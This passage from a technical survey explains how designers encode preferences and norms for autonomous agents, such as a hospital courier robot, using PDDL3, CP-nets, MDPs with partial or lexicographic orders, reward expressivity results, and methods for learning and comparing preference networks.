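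Strategies that put the goal first were less reliable. On one problem they visited 11,617 states, against 171 for PPLAN. Baier and McIlraith suggest that once these strategies have found a plan, they avoid any action that undoes the goal, even if it would satisfy a preference. The counts also favour HPLAN-QP, because they cover only the work needed to find the plan. PPLAN's first plan is guaranteed to be the best within the length limit, but HPLAN-QP usually has to search further to prove that its plan is the best.

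*On Compiling Away PDDL3 Soft Trajectory Constraints without Using Automata* (Percassi and Gerevini, 2019) presents a more compact method for weighted preferences. It adds at most two facts to track each preference. For the robot's rule, one fact records that the staff have received notice and the other records a violation. At the end of the plan, the robot must settle each preference with one of two artificial actions. "Collect" has zero cost but is available only if the robot has satisfied the preference. "Forgo" has a cost equal to the preference's weight. Any planner that minimises the total cost of its actions will also minimise violations.

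Percassi and Gerevini used this method with seven general-purpose planners on 100 problems from the 2006 planning competition, and compared the results with those of LPRPG-P, a planner that handles PDDL3 preferences directly. A planner's score on each problem was the cost of the best known plan divided by the cost of the planner's own plan, so a perfect total was 100. Five of the seven general-purpose planners beat LPRPG-P, which scored 69.78, and the best of them scored 78.51.

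The advantage depended on the type of preference. On sometime-before preferences alone, the type that fits the robot's rule, the best general-purpose planner scored 75.6 out of 80 and LPRPG-P scored 45.13. On preferences about the final state, LPRPG-P was slightly ahead, with 70.47 to 68.16. In TPP, a purchasing domain where final-state preferences had most of the weight, LPRPG-P scored 18.74 out of 20 and no general-purpose planner scored more than 9.68.

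Percassi and Gerevini also tested planners that guarantee an optimal plan, comparing their compilation with an older, automaton-based one by Wright, Mattmüller and Nebel. With the simplest heuristic, the planner using the new compilation solved 57 per cent of the problems in a storage domain, against about 25 per cent for the older method. In each of two other domains it solved 24 per cent, against 17 and 19 per cent. These figures are only roughly comparable because each team drew its own random sample of preferences, although Percassi and Gerevini had the disadvantage of a slower computer and half the time limit.

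### Choosing a method and spotting a bad specification

A sorted BDI script suits an agent that must react immediately and whose designers can write all its plans in advance. If the agent must find its own plans and only the final state matters, PrefPlan can use the designers' ordering without weights. For preferences about what happens during a plan, designers can use LPP if they can place their alternatives on a common scale, or PDDL3 if they can justify weights. PDDL3 offers the widest choice of planners. Designers with neither a common scale nor weights can compile each temporal rule into a final-state fact and rank it in a CP-net.

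A rule that the agent must never break should be a hard constraint, which both LPP and PDDL3 allow alongside preferences. The designers then have to decide what the agent should do when no plan satisfies it.

Some mistakes in a specification become visible when designers look at the resulting plans:

- **The outcome changes with the step limit.** The lower limit was too low for the robot to reach a better outcome.
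- **The outcome changes when someone reorders the variables or rules.** The designers have probably left out a statement of importance.
- **The plan includes an action that meets only the wording of a preference.** A robot that notifies the staff after leaving the room satisfies eventually(notified), but the notice comes too late to be useful.
- **The agent avoids a condition to escape the duty attached to it.** LPP treats a conditional preference as fully satisfied if its condition is false. A robot with the preference "if you collect a blood sample, deliver it on time" can satisfy it by never collecting samples, so collecting them must be a goal too.
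- **A plan that the designers consider ideal gets a poor value.** The mistaken "until" formula would fail this test, because it penalises staying out in silence.

Combining specifications from different sources can cause further problems. Suppose the robot moves to a second hospital, and its designers fill the gaps in their network with that hospital's preferences. Henckens, Mohajeri Parizi and Sileno (2021), in *Enriching a CP-Net by Asymmetric Merging*, give a procedure for this that keeps every strict preference in the original network. They warn that the merged network may contain a cycle. A new cycle suggests that the two hospitals disagree about which variable depends on which, and the designers then have to check that the merged network is consistent.

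The procedure can also create a tie where information is missing. If one network ranks a₁ above a₂ and a₃, and the other ranks a₅ above a₂ and a₃, the merged network treats a₁ and a₅ as equally good, although neither original network compares them. Leaving the pair unranked would be safer, because ties can make even an acyclic network inconsistent.

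## Planning when actions have uncertain results

The planners described so far assume that each action has one known result. A hospital robot can rarely count on that, because people block corridors and lifts break down. Suppose the courier robot can choose between two routes:

- **Route A** always gets the medicine there on time, but on one trip in ten a blocked passage forces the robot through the restricted room. If it enters, it notifies the staff.
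- **Route B** never goes through the room, but the delivery is always late.

Route A leads to qn't (stay out, silent, on time) with probability 0.9 and to q'nt (enter, notify, on time) with probability 0.1. Route B leads to qn't' (stay out, silent, late) for certain. The designers now have to rank what decision theorists call lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes.

Even a complete ranking of the outcomes does not determine which route the robot should take. Suppose the designers say that the room matters more than the deadline, so that qn't ≻ qn't' ≻ q'nt. Penalties of 4 for entering and 2 for lateness fit this order. Route A then has an expected penalty of 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 and route B an expected penalty of 2, so the robot takes route A. Penalties of 40 and 2 fit the same order, but they raise route A's expected penalty to 4 while route B's stays at 2, so the robot takes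 route B. A late delivery ranks between the two possible results of route A, but the ranking does not show how close it is to either.

The usual model for longer tasks is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A policy tells the agent which action to take in each state. Every policy produces a probability distribution over trajectories, and therefore over outcomes. The two routes are very simple policies.

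### The expected utility axioms

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s when an agent can rank lotteries by averaging one number per outcome. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, state the four axioms as follows, for all lotteries p, q and r:

1. **Completeness:** p ≽ q or q ≽ p.
2. **Transitivity:** if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r.
3. **Independence:** for every α from 0 up to but not including 1, αp + (1 − α)q ≽ αp + (1 − α)r if and only if q ≽ r.
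4. **Continuity:** if p ≽ q ≽ r, then some α between 0 and 1 makes αp + (1 − α)r ∼ q.

Here αp + (1 − α)q means facing lottery p with probability α and lottery q otherwise. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) explains independence with two coins that have the same chance of landing heads. Both coins yield chocolate on tails, but on heads the first yields an apple and the second a banana. Someone who prefers apples to bananas should prefer the first coin, however likely heads is.

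Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if they rank lotteries by the expected value of some utility function u. This function is unique up to multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant. It therefore fixes the relative sizes of the differences in utility between outcomes, which the ordinal utilities of earlier sections do not.

Continuity also lets designers measure those gaps by asking themselves what risk of entering the room would make routes A and B equally good. If the answer is 50 per cent, entering is twice as bad as arriving late, as with penalties of 4 and 2. If it is 5 per cent, entering is twenty times as bad. The weights then reflect a choice the designers have considered, although they may find the question hard to answer.

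A plain CP-net lacks completeness. The robot's network does not rank entering against lateness, so it is consistent with very different penalties. Penalties of 4 for entering and 2 for lateness favour route A. If the penalty for lateness is 0.2 instead, route B is better, because its expected penalty is 0.2 and route A's is 0.4. The network therefore leaves the routes unranked. Bowling and colleagues point to a utility theory without completeness that Robert Aumann published in 1962.

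### Absolute priority under risk

Lexicographic preferences keep completeness but give up continuity. If the room norm has absolute priority, the robot first compares the routes' chances of entering the room and considers the deadline only if they are equal. It picks route B, even if route A's risk is one in a million. Route A is better at zero risk but worse at any risk above zero, so no level of risk makes the two routes equally good.

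Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences satisfying the other three axioms still have expected utilities, but that each utility may be a list of numbers compared lexicographically. For the robot, the list could be the negative of the chance of entering, followed by the negative of the chance of being late. Route A scores (−0.1, 0) and route B scores (0, −1), so B ranks higher because its first number is larger.

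Shakerinava and colleagues give a simple condition under which two numbers are enough. Their "Safety First" axiom concerns an outcome o† so bad that, for all lotteries p and q over safe outcomes and every ε > 0,

εo† + (1 − ε)p ≺ q.

An agent with such preferences first maximises the probability of staying safe, then maximises expected utility among equally safe options. The theorem suits disasters better than norms with contrary-to-duty obligations. In the version for sequences of events, an unsafe event is terminal, so nothing after it affects the utility. If entering the room were such an event, the robot would have no reason to notify the staff afterwards. Hausner's longer lists avoid this because the designers can count entries into the room in the first number and missing notifications in the second.

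No finite penalty can reproduce absolute priority at every level of risk. If the penalty is c for entering the room and 2 for lateness, the robot chooses route A whenever that route's risk of entry is below 2/c. With the penalty of 22 that protected the room on a shift of ten deliveries, the robot chooses route B at a 10 per cent risk, because the expected penalty of 2.2 on route A exceeds the penalty of 2 for lateness. At 9 per cent, the expected penalty falls to 1.98 and the robot chooses route A. If the designers know the environment and it will not change, they may still find a penalty large enough for the policies available there.

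Absolute priority can also be too strict. A real robot's sensors can always fail, so every route carries some risk of entering the room. The robot would accept any delay to reduce that risk from two in a million to one in a million, and the deadline would rarely affect its choice. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that lexicographic objectives suit only goals that an agent must not trade off, and that such goals may be less common in practice.

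Designers could instead limit the risk to, say, 5 per cent and minimise lateness within that limit. In such constrained MDPs, an agent may have to randomise. The robot would take route A on a random half of its trips, for an overall risk of 5 per cent. This violates independence, because route B is better than route A, which exceeds the limit, but an even chance of A or B is better than B. By contrast, a finite lexicographic MDP with suitable discounting of future rewards always has a deterministic policy that is best from every starting state.

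### Comparing policies with a partial order

In *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments*, Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu (2024) show how to plan under uncertainty when the user's preferences don't compare every pair of goals. The user writes goals in temporal logic and states which are better than others. A trajectory may satisfy several goals, so the method keeps only its most preferred ones, those that no other satisfied goal outranks. One trajectory is at least as good as another if each of its most preferred goals is at least as good as some most preferred goal of the other.

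This rule works badly unless the goals exclude one another. Suppose the robot's designers state two goals, "stay out" and "deliver on time", and leave them unranked. A trajectory that achieves both has two most preferred goals, while a trajectory that achieves only "stay out" has a single most preferred goal. The second trajectory is at least as good as the first, because "stay out" is at least as good as itself. The first is not at least as good as the second, because "deliver on time" is not at least as good as "stay out". The rule therefore ranks achieving one goal strictly above achieving both. Designers can avoid this by writing each goal as a complete result, such as "stay out and deliver on time".

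To make the preferences usable in planning, Rahmani and colleagues build a preference automaton. It runs the automata for all the goals side by side, so its state shows which goals the trajectory has satisfied so far. It replaces accepting states with a graph that groups states with the same most preferred goals among those satisfied, and shows which groups are better. The planner combines this automaton with the MDP, so each final state of the combined process shows how good the trajectory was.

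The planner also needs a way to compare distributions over those final results. Let U be the set of possible results, let {x}↑ be the results at least as good as x, and let {x}↓ be the results that x is at least as good as. Rahmani and colleagues use three stochastic orders, each of which compares policies on a different family of subsets of U:

- **Strong:** every set X that contains all results at least as good as any of its members, so that X = X↑.
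- **Weak:** the set {x}↑ for each result x.
- **Weak\*:** the set U ∖ {x}↓ for each result x, which leaves out x and everything that x is at least as good as.

Each family also includes U and the empty set, on which policies always tie. For any of the three orders, policy π dominates policy π' if

P^π(X) ≥ P^π'(X) for every set X in the family,

with a strict inequality for at least one set. Here P^π(X) is the probability that π ends in X. The strong order is the same as stochastic dominance. If one policy dominates another in it, every utility function that respects the partial order gives the first policy at least as high an expected utility.

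For the robot's two routes, only three results are possible. A punctual delivery without entry is better than each of the other two, which are incomparable. The orders use these sets:

| Set of results | Route A | Route B | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out and on time | 0.9 | 0 | Strong, weak |
| Stay out, on time or late | 0.9 | 1 | All three |
| On time, with or without entry | 1 | 0 | All three |

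Route B is more likely to stay out and route A is more likely to be on time, so all three orders leave the routes unranked. Including all eight outcomes of the original network gives the same answer.

Stating that the room matters more than the deadline does not change this. The results then have a complete order, and the three stochastic orders coincide, but route A is still more likely to produce the best result and route B is still more likely to avoid the worst. An importance statement can therefore settle a choice between certain results without settling the choice between actions that might lead to them. If the designers state that the deadline matters more, route A dominates, because a late delivery is the worst result and route A never produces one.

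The weak and weak\* orders can rank two policies in opposite ways. Rahmani and colleagues give an example with four results, where a is best, d is worst, and b and c are incomparable. The first policy never achieves a and gives b, c and d probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The second gives a, b and d probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The weak order ranks the second policy higher because it can achieve a. The weak\* order ranks the first higher because it is less likely to end in d. The strong order takes both considerations into account and leaves the policies unranked. Designers who care most about avoiding serious violations would therefore have reason to use weak\* rather than weak, but choosing between the two orders also means choosing an attitude to risk.

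### From stochastic orders to a policy

For each set in the chosen family, Rahmani and colleagues define an objective of maximising the probability of ending in that set. This gives an MDP with several objectives. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. They prove that every Pareto-optimal policy is undominated in the chosen stochastic order, so existing solvers for multi-objective MDPs can find undominated policies.

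Finding all such policies is generally infeasible, so the planner gives each objective a weight and finds the policy with the best weighted sum. Any positive weights respect the stated partial order, which limits the policies the designers should consider, but the choice among those policies again depends on weights. Under the weak order, the robot chooses route A if the weights are equal, and route B only if the objective of staying out has more than 90 per cent of the total weight.

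The garden experiment shows how much those weights can matter. A bee robot has to pollinate tulips, daisies and orchids with a battery that lasts twelve steps. It must hide when a bird enters its cell, and it cannot pollinate in the rain. Bob, who owns the garden, most wants it to pollinate tulips first and then another kind of flower. The worst result is to pollinate only daisies, only orchids or nothing. Pollinating only tulips and pollinating two kinds of flower without starting with tulips both rank in between, and these two results are incomparable.

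The combined process has 36,649 states and took about five seconds to build. Rahmani and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of weights for each stochastic order and computed a policy for each set. No policy in the sample dominated another, as the theorem implies, but their outcome probabilities differed widely. Among ten example policies for the weak order, the chance of pollinating only tulips ranged from 11.9 to 74.1 per cent, and the chance of pollinating two kinds without starting with tulips ranged from 1.1 to 80.6 per cent.

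The best result needs all twelve steps, so any delay from the bird or the rain rules it out. Its probability stayed below 25 per cent even when achieving it had 74 per cent of the weight.

In a second scenario, the robot moved in the intended direction only 70 per cent of the time. With equal weights on the objectives, the probabilities were:

| Movement and order | Tulips, then another kind | Two kinds, tulips not first | Tulips only | One other kind or none |
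|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable, any order | 24.1% | 5.3% | 69.9% | 0.7% |
| Unreliable, weak | 0.8% | 82.1% | 12.0% | 5.1% |
| Unreliable, strong | 0.2% | 93.1% | 2.6% | 4.1% |
| Unreliable, weak\* | 0.0% | 95.3% | 0.7% | 4.0% |

Rahmani and colleagues describe the policies for unreliable movement as more conservative. The robot mostly gave up on pollinating tulips first, which the best result requires. Instead, it started with daisies or orchids and then pollinated a second kind of flower. It switched because of the equal weights, since Bob never ranked those two middle results and his stated preferences alone would not have led to the change.

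Several papers extend the approach. *Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives* (2025) applies preference automata to games. *Privacy-preserving Nash Equilibrium Synthesis with Partially Ordered Temporal Objectives* (2025) uses these automata to find equilibria, in which no agent gains by changing its own strategy. *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) studies how to learn an automaton from a person's comparisons.

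### Turning priorities into scores

A designer who can rank every result may prefer a method that returns one policy. *Probabilistic Planning with Prioritized Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives* (Li, Rahmani and Fu, 2023) adds two connectives to temporal logic. Ordered disjunction means "the first if possible, otherwise the second". Prioritised conjunction combines two preferences and gives priority to the first.

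The method counts the ways to satisfy a formula and ranks them from best to worst. The counts are added for ordered disjunction and multiplied for prioritised conjunction. A trajectory that satisfies the formula in the k-th best of m ways has a dissatisfaction score of k/(m + 1), and one that does not satisfy it scores 1. The planner minimises the expected score.

The robot's designers could give "stay out, otherwise notify the staff" priority over "on time, otherwise late". There are 2 × 2 = 4 ways to satisfy this formula:

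| Result | Score |
|---|---|
| Stay out, on time | 0.2 |
| Stay out, late | 0.4 |
| Enter and notify, on time | 0.6 |
| Enter and notify, late | 0.8 |

Route A has an expected score of 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.24, and route B scores 0.4. The robot takes route A, although the designers gave the room priority. The priority determines the order of the results, but the acceptable risk depends on the spacing of the scores. Because the scores are evenly spaced, the robot would accept any risk below 50 per cent, just as it would with penalties of 4 and 2.

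That spacing depends on how finely the designers describe the alternatives. Suppose they divide timing into eleven grades, and route B's delay falls into the second. Delivering late is then one step worse than the best result, and entering the room but delivering on time is eleven steps worse. At a 10 per cent risk of entering, route A is on average 1.1 steps worse than the best result, so the more detailed description of lateness makes the robot switch to route B to avoid that risk.

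### Slack and changing priorities

Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, keep the lexicographic order but relax it in two ways. Slack lets an agent give up a small amount on a higher-priority objective to do better on a lower one. The priority order can also depend on the state, as in the lexicographic trees described earlier. For instance, the hospital robot could put the deadline first when carrying emergency medicine and the room first otherwise.

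Their algorithm, lexicographic value iteration, optimises one objective at a time. For objective i, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the expected value of taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. The algorithm keeps only the actions that satisfy

maxₐ' Qᵢ(s, a') − Qᵢ(s, a) ≤ ηᵢ,

where a' ranges over the actions that higher-priority objectives have left available. It then optimises the next objective among the actions it has kept. If ηᵢ is zero, the priority is strict. For the robot, a slack of 0.1 or more in the chance of entering would keep route A available, and the deadline would then decide in its favour.

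An agent can use its slack at every step, so small losses can accumulate. To keep the total loss within δᵢ, Wray and colleagues limit the slack at each step to ηᵢ = (1 − γ)δᵢ, where γ is the discount factor, the weight of the next step's value relative to the present one. This bound can be very conservative. With γ = 0.9, one action may use only a tenth of the total slack. If choosing route A is a single action with a loss of 0.1, allowing it would require a total slack of at least 1, which would also permit certain entry. Wray and colleagues note that designers can relax the bound in practice.

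Slack also makes a choice between two options depend on what else is available. Suppose the slack is 5 percentage points. Route A is on time with a 10 per cent risk of entry, and route B is ten minutes late with a 6 per cent risk. Both are within the slack, so the robot takes route A. If route C then opens, which is an hour late with a 2 per cent risk, only risks up to 7 per cent are acceptable, so the robot switches from A to B.

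Wray and colleagues tested the method on semi-autonomous driving with real road maps of parts of ten cities. The car could drive itself only on roads with speed limits of at least 30 miles per hour. If the driver was attentive, travel time came first, with ten seconds of slack. If the driver was tired, avoiding fatigue came first. In the Boston example, the policy chose a more direct route for an attentive driver and a longer route with more autonomous driving for a tired one.

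The calculation took between 1.1 and 4.4 times as long as ordinary value iteration with weights. For New York, the largest map, it took about four and a half hours on a standard processor and under nine minutes on a graphics processor. Wray and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges only under an extra assumption, because states with different priorities can affect each other's values. The assumption is roughly that the group of states with the largest error settles first and then stays fixed.

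*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) adapts the layer-by-layer calculation to problems where the first objective is the largest single cost along a path and later objectives may be totals. This could suit designers who consider one serious violation worse than many minor ones. The planner has to include the largest cost so far in its state, even when it optimises the later objectives.

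### What a single reward cannot express

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy by trial and error from numerical rewards. A Markov reward depends only on the current step, such as the present state and action. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) examined three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial order over policies and a partial order over trajectories. For each, they found tasks that no Markov reward can express.

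The robot can illustrate one of their two types of counterexample. Suppose it passes two junctions and can go left or right at each. To be predictable, it should go the same way both times, and either way is fine. Write V(LR) for the total reward from going left and then right. If the rewards at each junction depend only on the turn taken there,

V(LL) + V(RR) = V(LR) + V(RL).

If LL and RR both receive the highest possible total, the two totals on the right must also be the highest, so any reward that makes the two acceptable policies optimal also makes the unacceptable ones optimal. In the other type of counterexample, the policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches, so their rewards are always identical.

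Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or proves that none exists. It runs in polynomial time for finite environments. They used it on random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some sets had no suitable reward. The proportion of sets with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

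Bowling and colleagues replied that each counterexample violates one of their assumptions. The unreachable-state case breaks the assumption that an agent should judge policies only by the histories they produce. The junction case breaks an axiom they add to the four for expected utility. Under this axiom, an extra step at the start of a history can weaken every preference about what follows by the same factor, but it cannot reverse one. At the junctions, the preference does reverse, because the better second turn is in whichever direction the agent went first. With all five axioms, a Markov reward always exists, provided the discount factor may vary between steps.

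Giving the agent a memory removes this obstacle. If the state records which way the robot went at the first junction, a reward at the second junction can depend on that direction. A preference automaton provides the same kind of memory for temporal goals.

Another response is to use several rewards. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, some multidimensional reward characterises it. Bowling and colleagues point out that this extra expressive power requires violating at least one of their axioms.

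A single reward generally cannot express lexicographic priorities, even with more memory or better-chosen weights. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards only if some weighted sum of those rewards gives the same ranking. No weighted sum gives a lexicographic ranking when at least two of the rewards are non-trivial and neither equivalent nor opposite to each other. This result concerns the ranking of all policies. Some Markov reward can always make a particular deterministic policy optimal. Skalse and Abate argue that the full ranking matters because agents in complex environments often fail to find the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly.

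*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that Markov rewards and linear temporal logic can each express some policy orderings that the other cannot, so temporal logic doesn't simply replace rewards.

A reward can also depend on the building it was designed for. Abel and colleagues prove that a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. Designers who move the robot to a second hospital may therefore need a new reward, even if the task, states and actions stay the same.

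## Testing a network against human judgement and ethical priorities

A robot that follows its network exactly will still behave badly if the tables misstate what people think. The courier robot's tables came from a few designers, and nobody has asked the hospital's staff when they would accept a robot in the restricted room. The designers could ask the staff directly, or let a program build the tables from their answers. They could also compare one person's preferences with an agreed set of ethical priorities.

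### When people accept a broken rule

In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) studied the familiar rule against cutting in line. They recruited 407 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept the data from the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant read about one setting: a deli (12 scenarios), a bathroom (7) or airport security (6). In every scenario somebody had a reason to go to the front, and participants said whether doing so was acceptable.

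Participants also rated how much better or worse off the line-cutter and the people waiting would be. A further question, about what the researchers call universalisation, was how people would fare if everyone in that situation cut in line. Half the participants gave these ratings before their judgements and half afterwards, but the order made no significant difference in any scenario.

| Setting | Reason for going to the front | Share who accepted it |
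|---|---|---|
| Deli | Diabetic who urgently needs sugar | 89% |
| Deli | Replacing a dropped spoon | 85% |
| Deli | Refill of tap water | 56% |
| Deli | Very hungry after a 24-hour medical fast | 31% |
| Deli | Questions about next week's catering order | 31% |
| Deli | Ordering a sandwich | 21% |
| Bathroom | About to vomit | 86% |
| Bathroom | Washing hands | 46% |
| Airport | Flight leaves in 20 minutes | 59% |
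| Airport | Flight leaves in three hours | 19% |

These shares combine both halves of the sample. The fractions in the paper's appendix fit groups that add up to 400 people, not 301, so they may include people who failed the attention check.

A flat ban on cutting in line would predict low acceptance in every case. Awad and colleagues also considered a ban with one exception, for people who do not want the main service that the others are waiting for. But most participants accepted the diabetic customer cutting in line to buy something, and most objected to the catering customer cutting in line only to ask questions.

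Universalisation correlated more strongly with the judgements than any other rating did. The line-cutter's own benefit seemed to have no effect, but the test compared people who had read the same scenario, so it shows only that those who saw a larger benefit were no more lenient. Need could still matter, and the gap between the diabetic and the person who had fasted suggests that it matters a great deal. The appendix also lists about a thousand such comparisons at a 5 per cent significance level, so around fifty would look significant by chance.

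Conditional norms are hard to write because the exceptions depend on the reason for breaking the rule and on how badly breaking it affects other people, so they do not form a short list. The hospital's designers should expect the same if they ask staff when a robot may enter the restricted room.

### Adding the situation to the network

In an ordinary CP-net, every variable is something the agent may have preferences about. Awad and colleagues wanted to include facts that the agent only observes, and estimates that it makes from them. Their extension, the SEP-net, has three kinds of variables:

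- **Scenario variables** describe the situation, such as the location and the reason for cutting in line. They have no parents and no preference tables.
- **Evaluation variables** are estimates, such as how much worse off the last person in line would be. They can depend on scenario variables and on each other, and a function supplies their values.
- **Preference variables** have ordinary preference tables and can depend on variables of any kind.

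A SEP-net compares two outcomes only if they share the same scenario and the same estimates. Unranked pairs were a problem in Cattown, where leaving the bobcat's table blank meant that more than half of all pairs had no ranking. They do no harm in a SEP-net, since the agent cannot choose between scenarios. For the robot, an emergency on the ward would be a scenario variable, the expected harm from a delay would be an evaluation variable, and entering the room would be a preference variable.

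An arrow straight from a scenario variable to a preference variable can represent a quick, rule-based judgement, while a path through the evaluation variables can represent a more deliberate one. Awad and colleagues drew a direct arrow from location because judgements about cutting in line at the airport differed from those at the deli and the bathroom. However, the reasons for cutting also differed between locations, so the arrow may partly reflect that difference in reasons.

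In the journal version of *When is it acceptable to break the rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2024) tested whether SEP-nets could predict individual answers. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025) give the main figures in a summary under the same title. The best SEP-net, which sorted the evaluation ratings into quartiles and predicted the most common answer in the training data, was right 78.7 per cent of the time. XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, was equally accurate, and a random forest reached 76.5 per cent. The SEP-net trained in 22 milliseconds and XGBoost in 109.

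As a baseline for these figures, always predicting the majority's answer for each scenario would be right about 72 per cent of the time, judging by the shares in the 2022 appendix. The participants' own ratings therefore add perhaps seven percentage points. About a fifth of the answers remain unexplained, probably in part because participants disagreed. A table row can only rank "acceptable" first or second, so it cannot express a split such as the 56 to 44 one over a glass of water. The probabilistic networks of Bigot and colleagues can, because they attach a probability to each row.

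The study also does not test the most distinctive features of CP-nets. Its network has only one preference variable, with two values, so there are no trade-offs between preferences and no parent takes priority over a child. To test those features, the designers would have to ask staff to compare whole outcomes, such as a needless notification and an entry that the staff know about.

### Learning the tables from comparisons

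Designers who don't want to fill in the tables by hand can have a program infer them from people's choices. The easiest comparisons to learn from are swaps, pairs of outcomes that differ in only one variable, because each swap tests exactly one row of one table.

People's everyday choices are seldom swaps, in which the two outcomes differ in only one variable. When a porter picks one route over another, the outcomes may differ in punctuality, noise and access to the room. To use that choice, a program has to check whether a candidate network agrees with it. Alanazi and colleagues report that this check is NP-hard even for acyclic networks with at most two parents per variable, and even if the outcomes being compared differ in at most two variables. However, a program can efficiently learn a good approximation of such a network from randomly chosen swaps.

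Passive data also cannot fill in rows for situations that never arise. If the hospital's porters have always stayed out of the room, their records don't show whether someone who enters should notify the staff. Contrary-to-duty obligations are the hardest norms to learn by observation because they apply only after someone has broken another norm.

A program that asks questions can choose its comparisons, and the number it needs depends on how varied the possible networks are. Learning theorists measure this variety by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which for CP-nets is the size of the largest set of swaps for which every possible pattern of answers fits some network. For n yes-or-no variables, Alanazi and colleagues prove that the dimension is 2ⁿ − 1 if any acyclic network is allowed, and at least (n − k)2ᵏ + 2ᵏ − 1 if no variable has more than k parents. By a classical theorem, learning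 a class of dimension d takes at least log₂(4/3) × d questions, or about 0.415d.

| Possible networks over 20 yes-or-no variables | VC dimension | Questions needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| At most one parent each | At least 39 | At least 17 |
| At most two parents each | At least 75 | At least 32 |
| Any acyclic network | 1,048,575 | At least 435,000 or so |

These are lower limits, and a real method may need more. If each variable has at most one parent, a program could proceed as follows for each variable X:

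1. Ask which value of X is better when all the other variables have their first value, and again when they all have their second.
2. If the answers match, X has no parent, because a parent would have changed the answer.
3. If they differ, give half of the other variables their second value and ask again. The answer shows which half contains the parent. Keep halving until one variable is left.

With twenty variables, step 1 takes 40 questions. Step 3 takes at most five questions for each of the 19 variables that can have a parent, so 135 questions are always enough. Alanazi and colleagues give an algorithm for such networks that also needs only comparisons between pairs of outcomes, and prove that it is close to optimal. They also extend the algorithm to networks with more parents.

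The procedure above would fail for a variable with two parents. The person in the earlier example prefers a red shirt if the jacket and trousers match. Changing both from black to white leaves the preferred shirt unchanged, so the answers to the first two questions would suggest that the shirt has no parents. A program has to try more combinations, which is one reason to limit the number of parents in advance.

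In another kind of question, the person sees a complete network and either accepts it or points out a mistake. An earlier algorithm by Koriche and Zanuttini uses both kinds, and the number of questions it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of variables. Alanazi and colleagues argue that no method can achieve this with pairwise questions alone. Pairwise questions are still easier to use in practice, because few people could spot the row of a proposed network that misstates their preferences.

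### Wrong and inconsistent answers

People sometimes misread a question or decline to answer. Alanazi and colleagues study a harder case, in which an adversary can choose which answers to corrupt, up to a limit. Under certain assumptions, their algorithm can still recover the exact network if each variable has at most one parent.

This is possible because a CP-net contains so much repetition. In a network of twenty yes-or-no variables, a row that depends on one parent applies to 2¹⁸, or 262,144, swaps. To check a doubtful answer, a program can change variables that should be irrelevant, repeat the question, and use the majority answer.

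Deciding which answers are errors is harder. Suppose staff nearly always prefer the robot to stay out of the room but prefer it to enter when a patient's alarm is ringing. A program that treats rare answers as noise will delete this exception, while one that treats every odd answer as an exception will add a parent each time, doubling the size of the table. Asking staff the same question again with the alarm still ringing distinguishes an exception from an error, because they will repeat their answer if the exception is real.

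Repeating a question does not help if everyone misunderstands it in the same way. If the staff all picture a robot that always notifies them correctly, the program will learn, with high confidence, the wrong row about entering the room.

When several people give the answers, inconsistency may just mean that they disagree. Labernia and colleagues, whose work Alanazi and colleagues describe, treat each person's departures from the group's preferences as noise around a shared network. That may be reasonable for choosing waiting-room music, but it is less so for a norm, because a dissenting minority may be the people the norm protects.

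### How far apart are two networks?

Even an accurate network of one user's preferences may conflict with what the hospital considers ethical. Loreggia, Mattei, Rossi and Venable proposed writing two CP-nets, one for the user's preferences and one for the ethical priorities, and measuring the distance between them. Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues (2018), in *On the Distance Between CP-nets*, define that distance by going through every pair of outcomes and adding:

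- 0 if both networks rank the pair the same way, or if neither ranks it;
- 1 if they rank it in opposite ways;
- p if only one of them ranks it, where p is at least 0.5 and less than 1.

Dividing the total by the number of pairs that at least one network ranks gives a distance from 0 to 1. This measure extends the Kendall tau distance, a standard way to compare two complete rankings. Setting p below 0.5 would break the triangle inequality, which requires the distance between two networks to be no greater than the sum of their distances to any third network.

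In this example, the courier robot's network is the ethical one, and a user agrees with it except that the user would rather the robot stayed silent when it has entered the room. With p at 0.5, the distance between the two networks is 4.5/23, or about 0.20. Two pairs count 1 each because the networks rank them in opposite ways, and five count 0.5 each because only one network ranks them.

The exact calculation quickly becomes impractical as variables are added. Nine yes-or-no variables give 130,816 pairs of outcomes, and twenty give about 550 billion. Loreggia and colleagues prove that even deciding whether the distance is zero can't be done in polynomial time unless P = NP, which would mean that every NP problem has a fast solution. They therefore offer two approximations that work directly from the tables.

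The first, O-CPD, requires an order of the variables that puts parents before children in both networks. It first copies rows where necessary so that each variable has the same parents in both. It then turns each network into a complete lexicographic ranking based on that order. The distance between these rankings is

Σ 2^(f + m − 1 − k) ÷ (2^(m − 1) × Σ 2^f).

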